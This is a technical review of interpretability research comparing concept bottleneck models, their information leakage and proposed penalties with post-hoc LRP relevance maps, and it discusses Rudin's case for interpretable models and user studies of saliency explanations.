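If the wing bar has a probability of 0.9, species A and B each get 0.45 and C gets 0.10. If the probability is 0.8, A and B each get 0.40 and C gets 0.20. The probability still affects the model's confidence, but A and B always tie, so the model can no longer use the difference between 0.9 and 0.8 to tell them apart.

Hard concepts usually lower accuracy. Makonnen and colleagues attribute this to training the concept predictor and the label predictor independently, which prevents them from communicating. Havasi and colleagues identify two kinds of information that hard models lose and propose a remedy for each.

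One cause of leakage is that the listed concepts do not contain all the relevant information about the label. One remedy is a side channel, a small set of extra, unnamed yes-or-no concepts that the model learns because they help predict the label. In the bird example, one of these could represent a long tail. Users can switch the side channel off when they need an answer based only on the named concepts. A small network then estimates the unnamed values from the named ones, so they add no further information from the photograph.

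Comparing predictions with and without the side channel gives a completeness score for the concept list:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The score is the information that the true concepts give about the label, divided by the information that the concepts and the image give together. For the three birds, the wing bar provides 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the species, so the score is 0.58. A low score indicates that the list lacks important concepts.

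Hard models also lose the relationships between concepts. Suppose an animal could have either fur or scales, and a model assigns each a probability of 0.5. If it predicts them separately, it assigns a 25% probability to the animal having both. Havasi and colleagues therefore use an autoregressive predictor, which predicts the concepts in sequence and bases each prediction on the earlier ones, so it can rule out scales after predicting fur.

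They report that these changes make hard models about as accurate as leaky ones, with far better concept predictions and responses to corrections. Later tests partly support this. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies on CUB of 64.4% for an independently trained hard CBM, 70.8% for a jointly trained CBM with ordinary scores and 76.1% for an autoregressive one, compared with 91.9% for an ordinary network. But an autoregressive predictor cannot supply a missing concept. When Almudévar and colleagues used concepts that carried little information about the answer, the autoregressive model's accuracy fell to 24% on one data set and 30% on another, while ordinary CBMs stayed at about 100%.

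### The minimal CBM

Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous scores but penalise the surplus information in them. Their minimal CBM minimises a loss with three terms:

loss = L_Y + β · Σⱼ L_Cⱼ + γ · Σⱼ KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

The first two terms are the label loss and the concept loss of an ordinary CBM, with the concept loss weighted by β. The new KL term penalises, for each score zⱼ, the difference between the score's distribution given the image and its distribution given only the true concept cⱼ. It is zero when the image adds no information about the score once the concept is known. The weight γ sets how strict the bottleneck is.

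For a yes-or-no concept, the target score is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the model adds random noise with standard deviation 1 to its score. The KL term is then half the squared distance between the score before noise and the target.

In the bird example, 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to logits of about 2.2 and 1.4, so the penalties are 0.32 and 1.30. The ordinary concept loss is small for any high score, but this penalty reaches zero only if every bird with a wing bar gets the same score. The noise also makes small differences harder to exploit. Even if the gap between 2.2 and 1.4 remained, the best cut-off between them would tell A from B correctly only 66% of the time.

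Almudévar and colleagues tested the model on five data sets with deliberately incomplete concept lists. They measured leakage as how much of the uncertainty about the omitted properties the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts explained. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a minimal CBM under the strongest penalty.

| Data set | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
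|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty removed the measured leakage on the two artificial data sets, MPI3D and Shapes3D, but hardly reduced it on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for varied images. They interpret the minimal CBM's loss of accuracy as a sign that it relies less on information outside its concepts, not as a defect, because the models predict concepts about equally well.

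However, their measure can miss leakage. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage was only 2.5%, yet the model still identified every object's shape. The concepts contain little information about shape, as the 30.1% under the strong penalty shows, so the scores must have carried it. The measure missed this because it covered only floor and wall colours.

Correcting several concepts sometimes increased an ordinary CBM's errors. With a weak or medium penalty, minimal CBMs improved more than the autoregressive model on CIFAR-10 and CUB, especially when the researchers corrected only some concepts. On AwA2, where there was little leakage, all the models responded almost identically to corrections.

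### Penalties that aim to preserve accuracy

Galliamov and colleagues also penalise information in the concept scores, but their objective rewards information that helps to predict the label. They maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β · I(X; C)

where X is the image, Z the network's internal representation, C the concept scores and Y the label. The first term ties the scores to the representation, the second rewards scores that predict the label, and the third penalises everything the scores retain about the image.

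Taken literally, this objective does not forbid useful leakage. If only species A and B occur, the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 adds one bit to I(C; Y) and one bit to I(X; C). With β = 0.5, the value Galliamov and colleagues used, keeping the gap improves the last two terms combined by half a bit. The minimal CBM's penalty, however, would treat the whole gap as surplus. The practical versions of the objective also train the scores on concept labels, which may discourage leakage.

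Galliamov and colleagues tested two versions of the penalty on CUB, AwA2 and aPY, a set of everyday objects and animals. For a jointly trained CBM, the version that directly estimates I(X; C) raised accuracy from 70.8% to 72.6% on CUB and from 79.7% to 86.0% on aPY. It lowered accuracy on AwA2 from 87.6% to 87.4%. Several other models also did slightly worse on AwA2, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong.

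Leakage on CUB was measured with the oracle impurity score, which is higher when concept scores predict one another better than the true concepts do. With the full concept list, the penalty reduced the score from 4.7 to 2.0. With the most informative half of the concepts removed, the score was 16.3 without the penalty and 13.2 with it. Removing those concepts increased leakage far more than the penalty reduced it.

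Accuracy rose steadily as Galliamov and colleagues corrected more groups of concepts in the penalised models, whereas ordinary jointly trained CBMs sometimes lost accuracy partway through. The reason the penalty helps is less clear. It is meant to reduce the information a model retains about the image, yet some ordinary CBMs retained less than the penalised models. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that ordinary CBMs also discard useful information, while the penalised ones discard more selectively. Their tests of different values of β were inconclusive.

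Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise leakage about the label directly. Their f-CBM, which can process images and text together, adds this term for each concept:

[ (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y) ]²

The penalty is the squared difference between the label information in the score and in the true concept, each measured as a fraction of the label's total uncertainty. In the example with three birds, a leaky wing-bar score identifies all the species, so it provides 100% of the information, while the true concept provides 58%. The penalty is therefore 0.42², or 0.18. Squaring the difference also penalises a score that carries less information than the true concept.

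The f-CBM also has a more flexible label predictor, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. It learns a curve for each concept's contribution to each class and adds the contributions. For example, the contribution of athletic performance to "sports" can rise and then level off. A linear predictor cannot represent this, so the concept layer may distort its scores to compensate. The curves remain readable, but the predictor only adds them, so it still could not solve the earlier task in which exactly one of two concepts must be present.

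On N24News, which pairs news articles with pictures, the f-CBM was 97.7% accurate, compared with 98.5% for an ordinary network. Its concepts-task leakage was 0.005, compared with 0.027 for an independently trained CBM. It also came close to the ordinary network's accuracy on two text collections, AG News and DBpedia. On a version of CUB with 15 species, it was 79.3% accurate, compared with 66.2% for the independent CBM and 91.3% for the ordinary network. With a larger underlying model, the f-CBM was still more accurate than the independent CBM on CUB, but it leaked more (0.045 compared with 0.025).

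Moreau and colleagues report the effects of corrections only for N24News, where the f-CBM was the only model that improved consistently. They took the "true" concept values for these corrections from automatic similarity scores. Such scores can contain surplus information, such as the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, which the leakage measure would count as part of the concept. For CUB, they generated a text description of each bird from its attributes, so the text input revealed many of the concepts.

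These results cannot establish which penalty works best. Almudévar and colleagues measured information about omitted properties, Galliamov and colleagues about other concepts, and Moreau and colleagues about the label. Their CUB tasks also differ in the number of species or concepts. Almudévar and colleagues measured autoregressive models before the step that turns scores into yes-or-no values, so their finding that these models leak as much as ordinary CBMs does not mean that the leaked information reaches the label predictor.

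### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to removing leakage regardless of the consequences. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that incomplete concept lists are normal outside benchmarks. Labelling many concepts is expensive, and nobody can know in advance which ones a future task will need. Automatically generated lists do not solve the problem of incompleteness, since models that use them usually remain less accurate than ordinary networks. A model that uses only an incomplete list must lose accuracy, just as the wing-bar model cannot tell A from B.

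The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** The surplus information supplies what the concepts leave out about the label.
- **Localization.** The part of the representation that changes when someone corrects a concept contains that concept's information about the label, so the surplus survives the correction.

In the bird example, a separate channel for tail length meets both conditions. But separating the channel is not enough by itself. If the channel identified the whole species, the label predictor could ignore the wing bar, and correcting it would have no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a loss for wrong answers after every concept has been set to its true value:

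L_int = average of L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y )

Here C := c means replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones. This trains the label predictor to use the corrected concepts together with any other information in the image. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the supplied wing-bar value is simpler than encoding it again in another channel.

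The main experiment used only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. An independently trained CBM with little leakage was 47.6% accurate. A hybrid CBM, which adds 500 unnamed neurons to the named concepts, reached 73.3% when trained with L_int. It predicted the named concepts almost as well as the independent CBM, and correcting those predictions raised its accuracy further. Without L_int, corrections did not help a hybrid of this size.

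Espinosa Zarlenga also challenges the claim that leakage makes a model less interpretable, because people who make it rarely define interpretability in a testable way. One possible test is whether a leaky model relies on the same concepts as a model without leakage. For each species, the paper compared the five largest weights in the hybrid's label predictor with those in the independent CBM's, and on average 4.31 matched. Two independent CBMs with different random starting weights shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM.

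This shows that the two models largely agree on which concepts matter most, but it doesn't show how much of the hybrid's answer comes from those concepts. Five hundred unnamed neurons with small weights could together outweigh five named concepts with large ones. The hybrid's advantage of almost 26 percentage points suggests that the unnamed neurons contribute a lot.

The experiment also supports putting extra information in a separate channel more than letting it leak into a named score. On a version of AwA2 with only 9 of 85 concepts, CBMs with a single score per concept, trained jointly with L_int, were more accurate than the independent CBM before any corrections. But they lost accuracy as the researchers corrected concepts, because each correction overwrote the extra information in that concept's score.

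Espinosa Zarlenga does not dispute that leakage can make models unsafe, for example by letting them use misleading shortcuts, but considers this a general problem of neural networks. The problem is general, but users may choose a CBM because they want to see what its decisions depend on. A channel with 500 unnamed neurons could carry a shortcut such as the source tag in the horse photographs, and the concept list would not reveal it.

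### Disagreements about facts and purposes

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Havasi and colleagues propose a side channel as protection against leakage, while Espinosa Zarlenga counts such a channel as leakage. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that future models could store the missing information in a component separate from the named scores. All of them could therefore accept a model that handles tail length separately from the wing bar.

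The conflicting results on accuracy are also easier to reconcile given that the studies used different concept lists. Galliamov and colleagues measured higher accuracy with CUB's full list, which gives each species its own combination of concepts. A perfect concept predictor could identify every species from this list, so removing leakage need not reduce accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues and Espinosa Zarlenga used incomplete lists, for which some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable.

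The disagreement over removing leakage is about what the explanation is for. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can explain its predictions only partially, so the more accurate model is preferable. But a hard CBM's concepts fully account for how its label predictor reached an answer, even if they are not enough to identify the bird. A radiologist who wants the most accurate grade after correcting a concept may prefer the hybrid. A lender who must give reasons for rejecting an applicant cannot cite an unnamed neuron, and may have to accept lower accuracy or find the missing concept.

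The factual question is whether a model can use surplus information without distorting the effects of its named concepts. An experiment with artificial images could answer it. Researchers would choose a rule that determines the species from the wing bar and the tail, then leave the tail off the concept list. They would train several models with the same underlying network: one with hard concepts, one with hard concepts and a side channel, one with a minimal CBM's penalty, and leaky models with and without L_int. They would then make two changes to the test images:

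- Changing only the tail should leave the wing-bar score unchanged.
- Changing only the wing bar should change the answer as the rule requires, even for combinations that never occurred in training. Correcting the wing-bar score by hand should have the same effect.

If leaky scores passed both tests and were more accurate than hard concepts, reliable corrections would not require removing leakage. If only the side channel passed, researchers should keep the surplus information but move it to a separate channel. If every model with surplus information failed, the case for removing leakage would be much stronger.

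A user study could test whether leakage makes a model harder to interpret. Participants would see the model's concept scores and predict its answer, both before and after a correction to those scores. If they predicted a leaky model's answers much less accurately than a hard model's, the leakage would have made the model harder to understand.

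## Whether to explain a black box or replace it

Better propagation rules might fix some of the faults in relevance maps, but Rudin argues that for decisions with serious consequences, such as parole or medical treatment, people should stop explaining black boxes and use models that are interpretable by design. Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

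The argument has three premises:

1. An explanation that always matched the model would be the model, so nobody would need the original.
2. An explanation that sometimes departs from the model is unsafe for consequential decisions, because users cannot tell when it is wrong.
3. Equally accurate interpretable models often exist, so giving up the black box usually costs little.

### Accurate models that people can read

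The evidence for the third premise comes mainly from data in tables, with columns such as age or income. In one example, three rules replace COMPAS, the proprietary risk score. They predict that a person will be arrested within two years if that person

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three past offences, or
- has more than three past offences.

The CORELS algorithm found these rules by minimising the share of training cases misclassified plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule stays on the list only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS.

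Short rules also make clerical mistakes less likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

Rudin reports similar results elsewhere. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Understanding the models helped more than switching algorithms, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted defaults as well as black boxes did, and one won a prize.

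Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's example is a network that learns prototypes, which are parts of training images such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin says such networks are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. But in Koh and colleagues' study, even the best CBM was less accurate on birds than an ordinary network. The third premise is therefore well supported for tables of meaningful data but less well supported for images.

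Rudin suggests that regulators could ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Whether the first premise applies to LRP

The first premise concerns explanations as Rudin defines them, which are separate models that are supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour, like the linear model that ProPublica fitted to COMPAS scores. LRP instead calculates relevance from the network's own weights and activations, so a statement such as "the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time" has no direct meaning for a relevance map.

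We can still turn some maps into models. In the earlier network with two inputs, LRP-0 gives relevances of 3 and 2 for inputs of 1 and 2. Dividing each relevance by its input gives 3 and 1, which are the network's slopes, and the linear model

3x₁ + x₂

This linear model matches the network exactly when both hidden neurons are active, but not otherwise. For inputs of 1 and 5, the first hidden neuron is inactive, and the network outputs 9 while the linear model outputs 8.

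An explanation can therefore be exactly right about part of a model without being the whole model. Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" does not follow for an explanation that covers only a limited region and states its limits. The claim is more convincing for one meant to cover every input, because listing the linear model for every region would reproduce the whole network, as the first premise implies.

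Even a full list of its parameters would not make a large network interpretable, although Rudin suggests that a perfectly explained model would be. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that such a list is entirely faithful but too complex for anyone to understand. A useful explanation therefore has to leave out some of the model's details.

Rudin objects that a heatmap shows where a network found its evidence but not what it did with that evidence, and this objection applies to LRP more directly. In Rudin's example, the attention maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on a photograph of a dog look essentially the same. These were not LRP maps, but LRP's z-plus rule produced nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog in the experiment by Sixt and colleagues. Researchers often show only the map for the correct class, which would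 hide the problem.

The second premise holds for LRP whenever the person relying on a map cannot check it. There is no single error rate for LRP maps, because it depends on the rule, the network and the question. A developer can check a map by editing the highlighted part of the image and running the network again, but a defendant usually cannot.

### Many models that fit the same data

Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to explain why accurate interpretable models should exist. The effect is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best model's.

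A limited amount of data cannot single out one model, so this set may be large. Rudin argues that if it contains enough different models, simple and accurate models can probably approximate some of them. Very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data, which suggests that large Rashomon sets are common. This is a reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one, because even a very large set of image classifiers could contain only networks that nobody can interpret.

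Madsen and colleagues use the same effect to argue that post-hoc explanations are arbitrary. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every training example, and the correct output is always their sum. The table lists models that all fit the data perfectly, with each model's LRP-0 relevances when both inputs are 1 and its output if x₂ alone fell to 0.

| Model | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Output if x₂ falls to 0 |
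|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x₁ − x₂ | 3 | −1 | 3 |

The second input has no effect in one model, supports the output in another and opposes it in the third. Madsen and colleagues cite Brunet and colleagues, who found such sign reversals between real models of nearly identical accuracy. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would describe only the model that one training run happened to produce.

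However, the last column shows that the explanations differ because the models do. Someone judged by the third model needs to know that x₂ counts against them, even if another training run would have produced a different model. The Rashomon effect is therefore an objection to treating relevance as a fact about the data or as lasting advice, but not to using LRP to audit a particular model. Madsen and colleagues, citing work by Pawelczyk and colleagues, note that a lender that retrains its model may make its earlier recommendations useless.

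Their remedy is to choose the terms of the explanation before training. Every run of their language model uses the same list of concepts, and training on masked text gives "this word is absent" a consistent meaning. But they acknowledge that different runs still produce different parameters. The three models in the table already share the same named inputs but differ in how they use them.

The Rashomon effect therefore applies to interpretable models too. Margeloiu and colleagues found that two CBMs trained in different ways assigned very different importance to the same bird concepts. But because interpretable models are readable, people can compare them and reject those that make no sense. Rudin sees this choice as a benefit for experts, who could discard 3x₁ − x₂ if they know that x₂ cannot lower the outcome.

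### What an explained model reveals about the world

Scientists often explain a model because they want to understand the phenomenon it predicts. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that moving from an explanation of the model to an understanding of the phenomenon requires more support than researchers usually give. Their argument covers methods including LRP and concept relevance propagation.

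They distinguish two checks. Reliability compares the model's predictions with what happens in the world, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model works with how the world works, so even perfect results on both would not show whether the two match. The three models in the table all predict the training data perfectly and have exact explanations, but they imply three different roles for x₂. To choose between them, a scientist would need an experiment that changes x₂ alone, or an established theory about what x₂ does.

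Oh and Jin distinguish between a scientist concluding that a phenomenon actually works as the explanation describes and concluding only that it might. Reliability and faithfulness cannot establish the first conclusion by themselves. The second makes the explanation a candidate hypothesis, but even this weaker conclusion needs outside support, such as earlier theory or a possible test, to separate a promising hypothesis from a quirk of the training data.

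The single-cell study by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fits this account. Its LRP maps could suggest genes to study without showing how those genes regulate one another.

Replacing the black box would not close this gap. The model 2x₁ is easy to read but may misrepresent how the phenomenon works. An interpretable model can also lack the relevant variable. If a data set records age but not smoking, the model may attribute a disease to age even though smoking caused it.

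### Explanations from an interested party

Developers and scientists usually want an accurate explanation, but a bank that has rejected a loan application may prefer one that the applicant cannot challenge. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. They argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable in adversarial situations because the bank has too much freedom to choose among plausible explanations.

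Their experiments on tables of data illustrate how much freedom it has:

- Four explanation methods gave markedly different results for the same person and the same income classifier. One ranked the first of 12 factors highly, while another gave most weight to the ninth.
- On a set of German credit data, each person had more than 100 possible counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have reversed the decision.
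- Two models agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, but their explanations differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. A provider could therefore change the explanation by choosing another model with almost the same decisions.

The bank can exploit this without lying or tampering with the software, by choosing a reasonable method and settings that happen to give a convenient answer. Bordt and colleagues used methods such as SHAP and LIME, not LRP, but LRP offers similar choices. In the two-input network, a lender that would rather not mention x₁ could use LRP-γ with γ set to 1, which ranks x₂ first.

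An outside examiner might catch an explanation that contradicts the decision, but would find it much harder to show that one plausible explanation is more correct than another. An examiner who can run the model can test its decisions directly, so Bordt and colleagues consider the explanation largely redundant in that case. They conclude that if society is unwilling to give the lender any discretion, it has to forbid the black box and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

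The kind of interpretable model matters. A published list of three rules leaves the lender nothing to choose after the decision. A CBM gives the lender more discretion, because the lender selects the concepts and trains the network that scores them. A score called "stable employment" could also contain information about the applicant's postcode, and this leakage could hide an unwelcome reason as effectively as a conveniently chosen relevance map.

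### How much one explanation rules out

Even if the lender is honest and uses a fixed method, the applicant might still learn very little. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what someone who cannot inspect a model learns from one explanation of one decision. Bordt and von Luxburg co-wrote both this paper and the 2022 paper on adversarial contexts.

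One way to judge whether an explanation is informative is to compare two sets of functions. The first contains every function that the model could be, given its prediction for an applicant. The second contains only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

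A model with one input shows why an explanation can fail this test. Suppose the model outputs 1 for an input of 1, and the lender reveals that its slope there is 2. The applicant might expect an output of 1.2 for an input of 1.1. But if the slope can change without limit, the function could turn sharply just after 1, and the output at 1.1 could be anything. If the lender also guarantees that the slope changes by at most 4 for each unit of input, the output must lie between

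1.2 − ½ · 4 · 0.1² = 1.18 and 1.2 + ½ · 4 · 0.1² = 1.22

The same explanation has become useful because the applicant knows something about the model as a whole.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative for functions with small slopes that change slowly, and SHAP becomes informative for trees with few levels. A provider can also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant's data. The model then needs to be simple only in that region, so the paper's title overstates its results.

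They did not analyse LRP, but they expect many of their negative results to apply to anything derived from the gradient, which would include LRP-0 in ReLU networks without biases. Other LRP rules also use the weights inside the network, so two networks that compute the same function can have different maps. The proofs do not directly cover those rules, but an applicant who sees only the map has no obvious way to use the extra information.

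The result matters a great deal for legal rights to an explanation, but less to a developer who can run the network on an input of 1.1. Bordt and colleagues found no general duty to explain in the draft of the European Union's AI Act. Günther and colleagues cite Article 86 of the final Act as an example of a right to an explanation, and find it hard to imagine that current local explanations would satisfy it.

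### When replacement is difficult

Some black boxes are already in use, and replacing them later does not help the people they affect now. Someone has to find out what these models do, as researchers did when LRP led them to the source tag the horse classifier relied on. Rudin describes a similar problem in a network for reading x-rays, which had picked up on the word "portable" printed on images from one type of machine. Rudin says that either an interpretable model or an explanation of the black box would have exposed this. So even on Rudin's account, explanations can help with troubleshooting, although a faulty explanation adds a second model to debug.

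Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose between an interpretable model and a black box. No decision tree can do the work of a language model that reads letters and medical notes, so Leonelli proposes placing an interpretable model between the language model and the decision.

In Leonelli's example, an office decides who is eligible for a benefit. The proposed system works as follows:

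1. Experts build a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. Here the variables include employment status, income, residency and past contributions.
2. The language model reads the application and suggests a value for each variable.
3. The Bayesian network checks whether the values are consistent and asks the language model to look again if they are not.
4. Once the values are consistent, the Bayesian network calculates the result, and a language model puts it into words.

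An applicant could then challenge a particular variable or connection. But this is a proposed design, and Leonelli considers the step from text to variables its most uncertain part. The design has the same weakness as a CBM, because an opaque model still supplies the values that the readable part uses. If the language model misreads a payslip as two months' income instead of one, the Bayesian network may detect no inconsistency and produce a wrong result from the wrong income, even though its calculations are correct.

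Another objection is that people may not know which concepts a good model needs. Rudin replies that an interpretable model might find the same hidden pattern as a black box if researchers design it to be flexible enough. Prototype networks support this reply because they can find useful parts of a bird without anyone naming them first. But when a network matches two birds' heads, the match doesn't show whether it compared their colour, shape or markings. The LRP heatmap of the Northern Flicker had the same limitation. When a model finds a pattern without a list of concepts, people may still have to work out what the pattern is.

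The label "interpretable by design" also needs testing. Madsen and colleagues accept this and list conditions such a model must meet. Its explanation must use quantities that take part in the prediction, correctly predict the effects of changing them, and rely only on changes of a kind that appeared in training. The names must also describe the quantities accurately, and the named quantities must account for enough of the prediction. A score called "sports" that also encodes gender could meet the causal conditions but fail the one about names.

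Barbiero and colleagues set a stricter condition for the named part. They argue that if a user fixes all the concepts, the output should be fixed too, so changing the background of a photograph should not affect it. A residual connection that can change the output violates this condition, but Madsen and colleagues allow one as long as the explanation includes its size. The same model could therefore count as interpretable under one definition but not the other.

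### How well people predict a model from its maps

If an explanation helps people understand a model, they should get better at predicting what the model will do. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this with LRP in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They showed 64 people photographs and asked whether a version of VGG-16 would recognise a cat or a horse in each one.

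For each of 14 photographs, participants first saw 12 similar images with the network's results. Six showed correct detections, three showed missed objects and three showed false alarms. Half the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph itself. Participants earned a bonus of 50 pence for each correct answer.

People with maps predicted the network correctly 60.7% of the time, and people without them 55.1% of the time. That is less than one extra correct answer out of 14, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The maps led people to mention specific image features, such as parts of the animal, that the network might be using, but this did little to help them predict its answer to a new photograph.

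The maps came from LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1, one of the rules that Sixt and colleagues later found to lose information about the class. A composite rule might have done better. The study therefore provides weak evidence for this version of LRP and little evidence about newer ones.

Colin and colleagues ran a larger study with 1,150 online participants. People studied examples of a classifier's decisions with or without heatmaps, then predicted its decisions on new images without heatmaps. A control group saw maps that marked visually striking areas and did not depend on the classifier. After the researchers excluded uncooperative participants, each task had 240 people, or 30 for each condition.

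The classifier in the first task used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. The second task used kinds of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified. The table gives participants' accuracy relative to that of people who saw no map, averaged over three sessions. A score of 1 means no improvement.

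| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, occlusion covers one patch at a time, and Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from a late layer. Maps could greatly help people predict the classifier's decisions when it relied on the background. By the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. No method helped on ImageNet, where users most needed to understand the classifier's mistakes.

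Colin and colleagues did not test LRP. The most similar method they tested was gradient × input, which was among the least useful in the first two tasks. This result is more relevant to LRP-0 than to LRP rules designed to produce cleaner maps.

They also found that standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which maps would help people. Those measures may still be right, because a map can describe a classifier accurately and be too complicated to learn from. But a high score on a perturbation test is not evidence that a map will be useful.

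### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

The background in the husky task was easy to see and name. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which users do not know what to look for. They trained models on data with artefacts they had chosen, so they knew which models relied on a shortcut. They tested heatmaps and similar attributions, concept-based explanations, and methods that list the most influential training examples.

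These explanations were ineffective when the user did not know about the artefact, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attributions also sometimes wrongly indicated that a model relied on a shortcut. A developer could therefore miss a real fault or try to fix one that did not exist. Adebayo now has a commercial interest in alternatives to post-hoc explanation, having helped build Steerling-8B, but this study came several years earlier.

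*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. Such tests compare explanations of models with and without a shortcut. If the explanations differ, they contain some sign of the shortcut, but an auditor who has no clean version of the model to compare against may still not recognise it.

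The work on PASCAL photographs supports both explaining a black box and replacing it. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the blue padding when they inspected LRP maps by eye, but found it when they used SpRAy to group the same kind of maps. How well LRP detects shortcuts therefore depends partly on how people search the maps.

### Limits on what people can take in

Interpretable models also have to be readable in practice. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which 1,250 lay users estimated a simple model's output better when the model had two inputs instead of eight and its weights were shown. A CBM with 112 bird concepts has far more than seven, and people can manage the 33,000 named concepts in Steerling-8B only if each explanation selects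 a few.

Explanations can also make people trust a model for no good reason. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive reviews. Highlighted words increased their trust in the model's predictions even when the highlights were random. A convincing LRP heatmap or list of concepts can have the same effect.

The trial by Bogani and colleagues tested CBMs and found no significant overall gain from showing people the concepts as well as the model's answer. This result and the LRP study's cannot show which approach helps people more, because participants in the CBM trial were trying to give the right answer themselves, while those in the LRP study were trying to predict the network's output.

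In a direct comparison, one group would get a black box with LRP maps, a second group a CBM, and a third group a short list of rules for the same task. Participants would predict each model's decisions and identify the wrong ones. None of these trials did this, so there is little evidence yet of what people do with readable models, and the case for replacing black boxes rests on what such models make possible.
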